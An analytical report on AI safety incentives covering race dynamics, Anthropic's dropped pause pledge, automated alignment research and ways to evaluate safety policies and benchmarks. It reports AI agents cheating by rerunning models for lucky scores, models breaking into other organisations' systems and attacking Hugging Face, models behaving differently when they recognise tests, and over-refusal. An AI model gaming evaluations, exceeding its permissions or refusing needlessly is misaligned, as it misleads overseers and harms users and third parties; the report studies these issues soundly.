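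We can't tell from the theory how common risk compensation is in AI. RLHF is a possible example, because it made chatbots reliable enough to sell and so encouraged developers to release more powerful ones. But nobody knows what they would have released without it. Studies of driving give reason for caution about the idea. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving. Developers may be more prone to risk compensation than drivers, because releasing a model is a deliberate decision and the reward for taking a risk is large.

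### Customers who reward caution

The main reply to the race models is that AI companies sell products every day rather than compete for one prize at the end, so they can lose a bank or a hospital as a customer after an accident. The CT scandal partly supports this reply, because Siemens and Philips improved their scanners even though neither had caused an overdose. In Tsoy's model, too, competition for customers makes deployers spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole.

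The two views can be compared within Han and colleagues' model. Private and common interests conflict under a wide range of conditions when the final prize, averaged over every round of the race, is much larger than what a developer earns each round. A company with large and steady sales has more to lose during the race. But if its managers believe that the first company to automate AI research will dominate every market, the final prize will still outweigh this year's contracts.

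Large customers also pay only for the safety that benefits them. A bank has little reason to ask whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon, or whether the developer's next model might escape control during training. Competition for the bank's business therefore does little to offset the pressure on developers to neglect those risks as they race each other.

### Years for a fix, months for a new model

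A developer that wants a fix may still get it too late. After the CT scandal, it took more than three years for safety patents to show a clear rise. Vaccine approvals took at least seven years to rise, and American carmakers needed 11 years to get three-way catalysts into most new cars. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026. Even at one new flagship model every three months, a developer would release a dozen models in three years and more than 40 in 11.

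Those older delays somewhat overstate the problem, because an AI developer can send a fix to every user in an afternoon. But research and lawmaking still take time. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main document on catastrophic risk, lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a period in which a legislature would struggle to amend a law even once.

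### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI systems could do safety research, they might shorten the delay. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

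The agents found an effective method for each of the ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also improved scores on tests the agents had not been trying to pass, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the humans received $150. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

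Cheaper research could make every instrument in this field more effective. A developer that expects a fix to return $10 million won't spend $20 million on it, but would spend $2 million. But the agents' choice of methods matters as much as their scores in judging whether they invented anything. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, training the model on its own honest answers, so most of this work was skilled refinement of known methods.

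When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI system judged sufficiently new, the agents' winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. This is some evidence that automated researchers can invent, but it covers only two problems and relies on an AI judge of novelty.

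The fixes may also have reduced general ability by amounts the study could barely detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were small, and a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop might be chance, but a drop on all ten looks more like an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability caused by making a model safer.

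A second experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds outside the test, developers could apply known safety training to each new model in days.

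### Problems nobody has measured

All of this depends on having a test to improve against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have one, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its later assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, so automated researchers could now work on it, which they couldn't have done before the accidents.

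Automated researchers may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The monitor that checked for cheating was another copy of Opus 4.8. It relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and a more capable agent might hide its intentions better.

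The same agents can also work on making models more powerful, and Chen and colleagues expect capability research to get quicker feedback than safety research on the hardest problems. So even if the wait for a safety fix shrinks from three years to one, more new models could be released during that wait than before. Automated research looks most useful for problems that already have good tests, which are often the ones customers were already paying to solve. For problems without good tests, governments could do more good by paying people to build them.

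### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 offers a rough check on the race models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do.

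Anthropic argues in the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The same happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that chooses complete safety while its rivals choose less will often lose, and the winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. Jones described the same reasoning to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races because it thinks it may be safer than the others. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

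The explanation is plausible, but a company that just wanted to get out of an expensive promise would say the same thing. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's voluntary promises. Whether or not the explanation is sincere, legislators shouldn't count on a voluntary pledge that becomes most expensive to keep exactly when it is needed.

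### Calls to slow down together

By September 2026 some of the same companies were asking for coordination. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

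The race models predict roughly this pattern. Evaluators slow a developer only a little, so it can accept them without waiting for its rivals. A developer that slowed down by itself could lose the lead, so Anthropic and OpenAI made no similar promise about their pace.

But OpenAI did temporarily slow down on its own. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in September, shelved a model it had planned to release in October. This is hard to explain with a strict winner-takes-all model. Both decisions came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when its reputation was at stake and another accident could have badly damaged the company. It seems that a leading developer will accept some delay after a public failure, which is much weaker restraint than promising to stop before one.

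Rivals might coordinate if each gained from it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and a trailing competitor agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it. Companies that agreed to delay products might break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. A government could also set one safety standard for all of them, so that careful companies would not lose ground to domestic rivals, though they would still face pressure from developers abroad.

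## Checking whether the incentive produced a real improvement

Suppose a government starts charging AI companies for harmful incidents. Two years later, developers publish more safety research, and their models do better on safety tests. Both might have happened without the charge, because safety research was already growing and newer models do better on most tests. An evaluator has to estimate what developers would have done anyway, then check whether safety has improved in practice as well as in the statistics.

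### The procedure

1. Choose an outcome before looking at the data. It should be close to the harm in question and hard for developers to change just by renaming their work.
2. Choose a comparison group that the policy didn't affect but that would otherwise have changed in a similar way. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, studied stricter safety rules at the University of California after the death of a research assistant. They compared laboratories that use chemicals and biological materials with ones that do only theory and computing.
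3. Date the shock from when companies first expected it. The European Union announced a limit on cars' carbon dioxide emissions in 2007, and carmakers responded long before it became binding in 2015.
4. Check earlier trends. If the two groups were already growing apart before the policy, the gap afterwards proves little.
5. Look for substitutes. A company might have moved researchers from other useful work, or reduced harm by withdrawing a product.

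The calculation itself is short. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in the affected group with the change in the comparison group. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Year before the policy | Year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 40 | 90 | 125% |
| Comparison papers | 100 | 150 | 50% |

If safety papers had grown at the same percentage rate as the comparison papers, there would have been 60. There were 90, so safety papers rose 50% relative to the comparison. But both groups grew by 50 papers, so an evaluator who compared the absolute increases instead would find no effect. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups start at different sizes, but the evaluator should choose the measure in advance.

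The 50% rise is also uncertain. If the counts vary as independent random events do, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 135%. An earlier trend could also explain the whole effect. If there had been 20 safety papers and 75 comparison papers one year before the first counts, safety papers would have doubled while the others grew by a third. That is the same 50% relative rise, and it would have happened before the policy existed.

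Relabelling could distort the result almost as much. If 20 of the 90 safety papers are ordinary papers with a new description, the true counts are 70 safety papers and 170 ordinary ones, and the rise in safety papers relative to ordinary ones shrinks from 50% to 3%.

Trends that began before an incentive was introduced can make its effect on AI safety very hard to measure. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A law passed at almost any point in those years would have preceded a big increase in safety papers, whether or not it caused any of them.

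### What to count

| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions with a known date and owner | Developers keep many defences secret, and some patented methods never get used |
| Papers | Research that developers and universities choose to publish | Authors can change the wording, and a paper may not lead to a working fix |
| Staff and computing power | Effort | Developers decide what counts as safety work, and effort may produce nothing |
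| Benchmark scores | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | Scores can rise with general ability, or because a developer trained for the test |
| Recorded harm | The thing the policy is meant to reduce | Reports depend on publicity and on how many people use AI |

The counts of developers' papers discussed earlier depend partly on keywords, and authors choose their words with funders in mind. *Science under threat* (2026) found that words banned by the US government became markedly less common in papers from American institutions that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation. The drop didn't come mainly from papers that acknowledged the foundation's money, and the government has no direct control over what researchers write in working papers. If researchers will drop words to protect their funding, some will presumably add "safety" to attract it.

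Staff and computing power are harder to exaggerate through wording, but outsiders can rarely check them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. The team doing this research broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that much.

Recorded harm is the most relevant measure but probably the least complete. Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents publicly, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that public databases use different definitions of an incident. Many records start as news stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that coverage shifts between themes such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, so a rise in one category may mean only that journalists became more interested in it.

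Official reactions to incidents aren't a good substitute for checking whether safety improved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Demand for action was greatest after incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes.

An evaluator also has to account for how much a system is used. If recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the number of conversations triples, the rate has halved, although more people have been hurt. Both the total and the rate matter, and calculating the rate requires the number of conversations, which developers hold.

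### Has anyone measured this for AI?

As of late 2026, no study from the previous two years seems to estimate how an AI rule or incident changed the amount or direction of safety research, and probably none does so for lawsuits either.

The closest evidence concerns privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, made collecting personal data riskier. In *Data-Biased Innovation* (2024), Frey, Presidente and Andres sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the technology needs. According to VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents for data-saving AI after the GDPR and fewer for data-hungry AI. This doesn't look like the continuation of an old trend, because the field moved towards data-hungry methods over the 2010s as a whole.

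That is decent evidence that a rule can redirect AI research, though the GDPR also appears to have lowered total AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established firms. But data-saving methods already existed, and companies could see what they were for. The result is much weaker evidence about a problem like hidden goals, where nobody knows what would work.

A descriptive study by Strauss and colleagues provides weaker evidence. They argue that companies have not focused their research on the issues they are being sued over, including copyright, the subject of nearly 30 lawsuits. They had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the companies would have done even less of this research without the lawsuits.

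Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for reactions to the EU's AI Act on Hugging Face, where developers share models, data and applications. They searched more than four million documentation pages, along with discussions and descriptions of changes, and found only a little over 1,500 records that mentioned the Act. Statements about compliance mostly covered who was responsible, and less often how anyone had complied.

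That is discouraging, but the main cut-off was 2 September 2026, only a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A developer could also have improved a model without mentioning the law.

### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

With so few other measures available, people tend to judge progress by benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Their title is a word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They worked in three steps:

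1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

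Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout this selection of their results:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
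| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist known tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

The general-ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks track ability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

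If a safety score correlates highly with models' general ability, it would probably have risen without the incentive. For example, if a model's truthfulness score goes from 60 to 75 after a new law, and models of its ability typically score 72 (invented figures), only three of the 15 points need an explanation other than ability. A cleaner test is to train the same model with and without the new technique. The property still matters even when the correlation is high, because people are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason.

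Negative correlations between capability and safety scores matter as much as positive ones, and people are more likely to overlook them. If sycophancy normally gets worse as models become more capable, a flat score over two generations could be a real achievement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of the same pattern in agents. On several benchmarks, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

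Whether a model appears to have improved can also depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common test of calibration, also reflects accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96. For a purer measure of calibration error, the correlation was only 0.20. A developer that wanted to look well calibrated could release a more accurate model and report its Brier score.

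Ren and colleagues overstate their point when they treat a high correlation between safety scores and capability as a sign that researchers should mostly work on other problems, since they also acknowledge that a safety technique can create such a correlation. If a technique works better on more capable models and every developer adopts it, safety scores will start to rise with capability. An evaluator who sees only the finished models could then mistake the technique's earlier success for safetywashing.

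### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept 48 for the main analysis. They found that some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same safety property. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. This held for models from before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

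One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used bias test. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

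Desai and colleagues also found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of needless refusal. If a rule rewarded refusals alone, developers could therefore get credit for progress while making a chatbot more annoying to use. They add that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, since "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things.

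Agent benchmarks have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

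Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from a sample of seven models. In that sample, models that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, and the two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so anyone evaluating an AI law will be tempted to rely on samples as small as seven models.

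### Cars that recognised the test

Carmakers have shown how far a test result can differ from real performance. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked things such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

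The cars kept passing the official test, so repeating it would not have exposed them. Automotive Fleet reports that regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University independently measured emissions on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. The agency also began screening other cars for such software.

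Volkswagen's fraud was unusual, but milder gaming affected the whole European car market. Reynaert (2021, *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*) studied the carbon dioxide limit there, which aimed for an 18% cut. Official emissions fell by 14% after the announcement, and fuel-saving technology seemed to improve twice as fast as before. In the working-paper version, only 30% of that acceleration was visible on the road, and the other 70% came from gaming.

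The 70% applies only to the extra progress after the announcement, so it doesn't mean that most of the 14% fall was fake. Still, Reynaert estimated that the policy cut actual emissions by only about 5%. An evaluator who trusted the official figures would have called the policy a success. In his model, better enforcement would have made companies adopt more expensive technology and left society better off, so the weak test was a larger problem than the idea of a standard.

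### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That year, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, led by Bronson Schoen, found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed someone was testing them than when they didn't.

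This doesn't show that models plan to deceive regulators, since a model may have learned only that certain situations call for extra caution. The effect on an evaluation is the same either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model oversteps its permissions in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of all other situations. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 5.5%. If the next version behaves identically but recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The developer could report a drop of about two thirds even though customers would see no improvement.

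Evaluators can check a sample of what agents do for real customers, while protecting the customers' privacy, which is the equivalent of measuring cars on the road. They can also build tests out of real tasks, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither method helps much with disasters, because a sample of ordinary use will rarely contain one and a realistic test of one is difficult to build.

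### Warning signs

A company can respond to a policy in ways that improve its own position without making its AI safer. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies sometimes use protective technologies to work around regulation, and that governments need technical experts to check whether the protection is real. Companies can also shift safety work to others, as the developer does in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* when deployers face a weak rule.

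A lack of reported incidents is hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research that found companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in their later financial filings. It also cites evidence that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, which gives companies some reason to be open. A charge on each reported incident would discourage reporting, and punitive damages for near misses might too, so fewer reports wouldn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

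None of these signs proves that a policy has failed, since withdrawing a dangerous product, for example, may be the right decision.

| Warning sign | What it might look like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Scores improve on the official test but not on new ones | Secret tests, and samples of real use |
| Relabelling | Safety research grows while closely related research shrinks | Whether outside experts, without seeing the label, would call the work safety research |
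| Product withdrawal | Harm falls because a company stops serving risky customers, as suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers | Harm per use, and who lost access |
| Responsibility shifted to others | New disclaimers and contract terms for an unchanged model | Whether the developer changed the model or cut its own safety work |
| Less disclosure | Fewer incident reports and less detailed test results | Reports from victims, customers and outside researchers |
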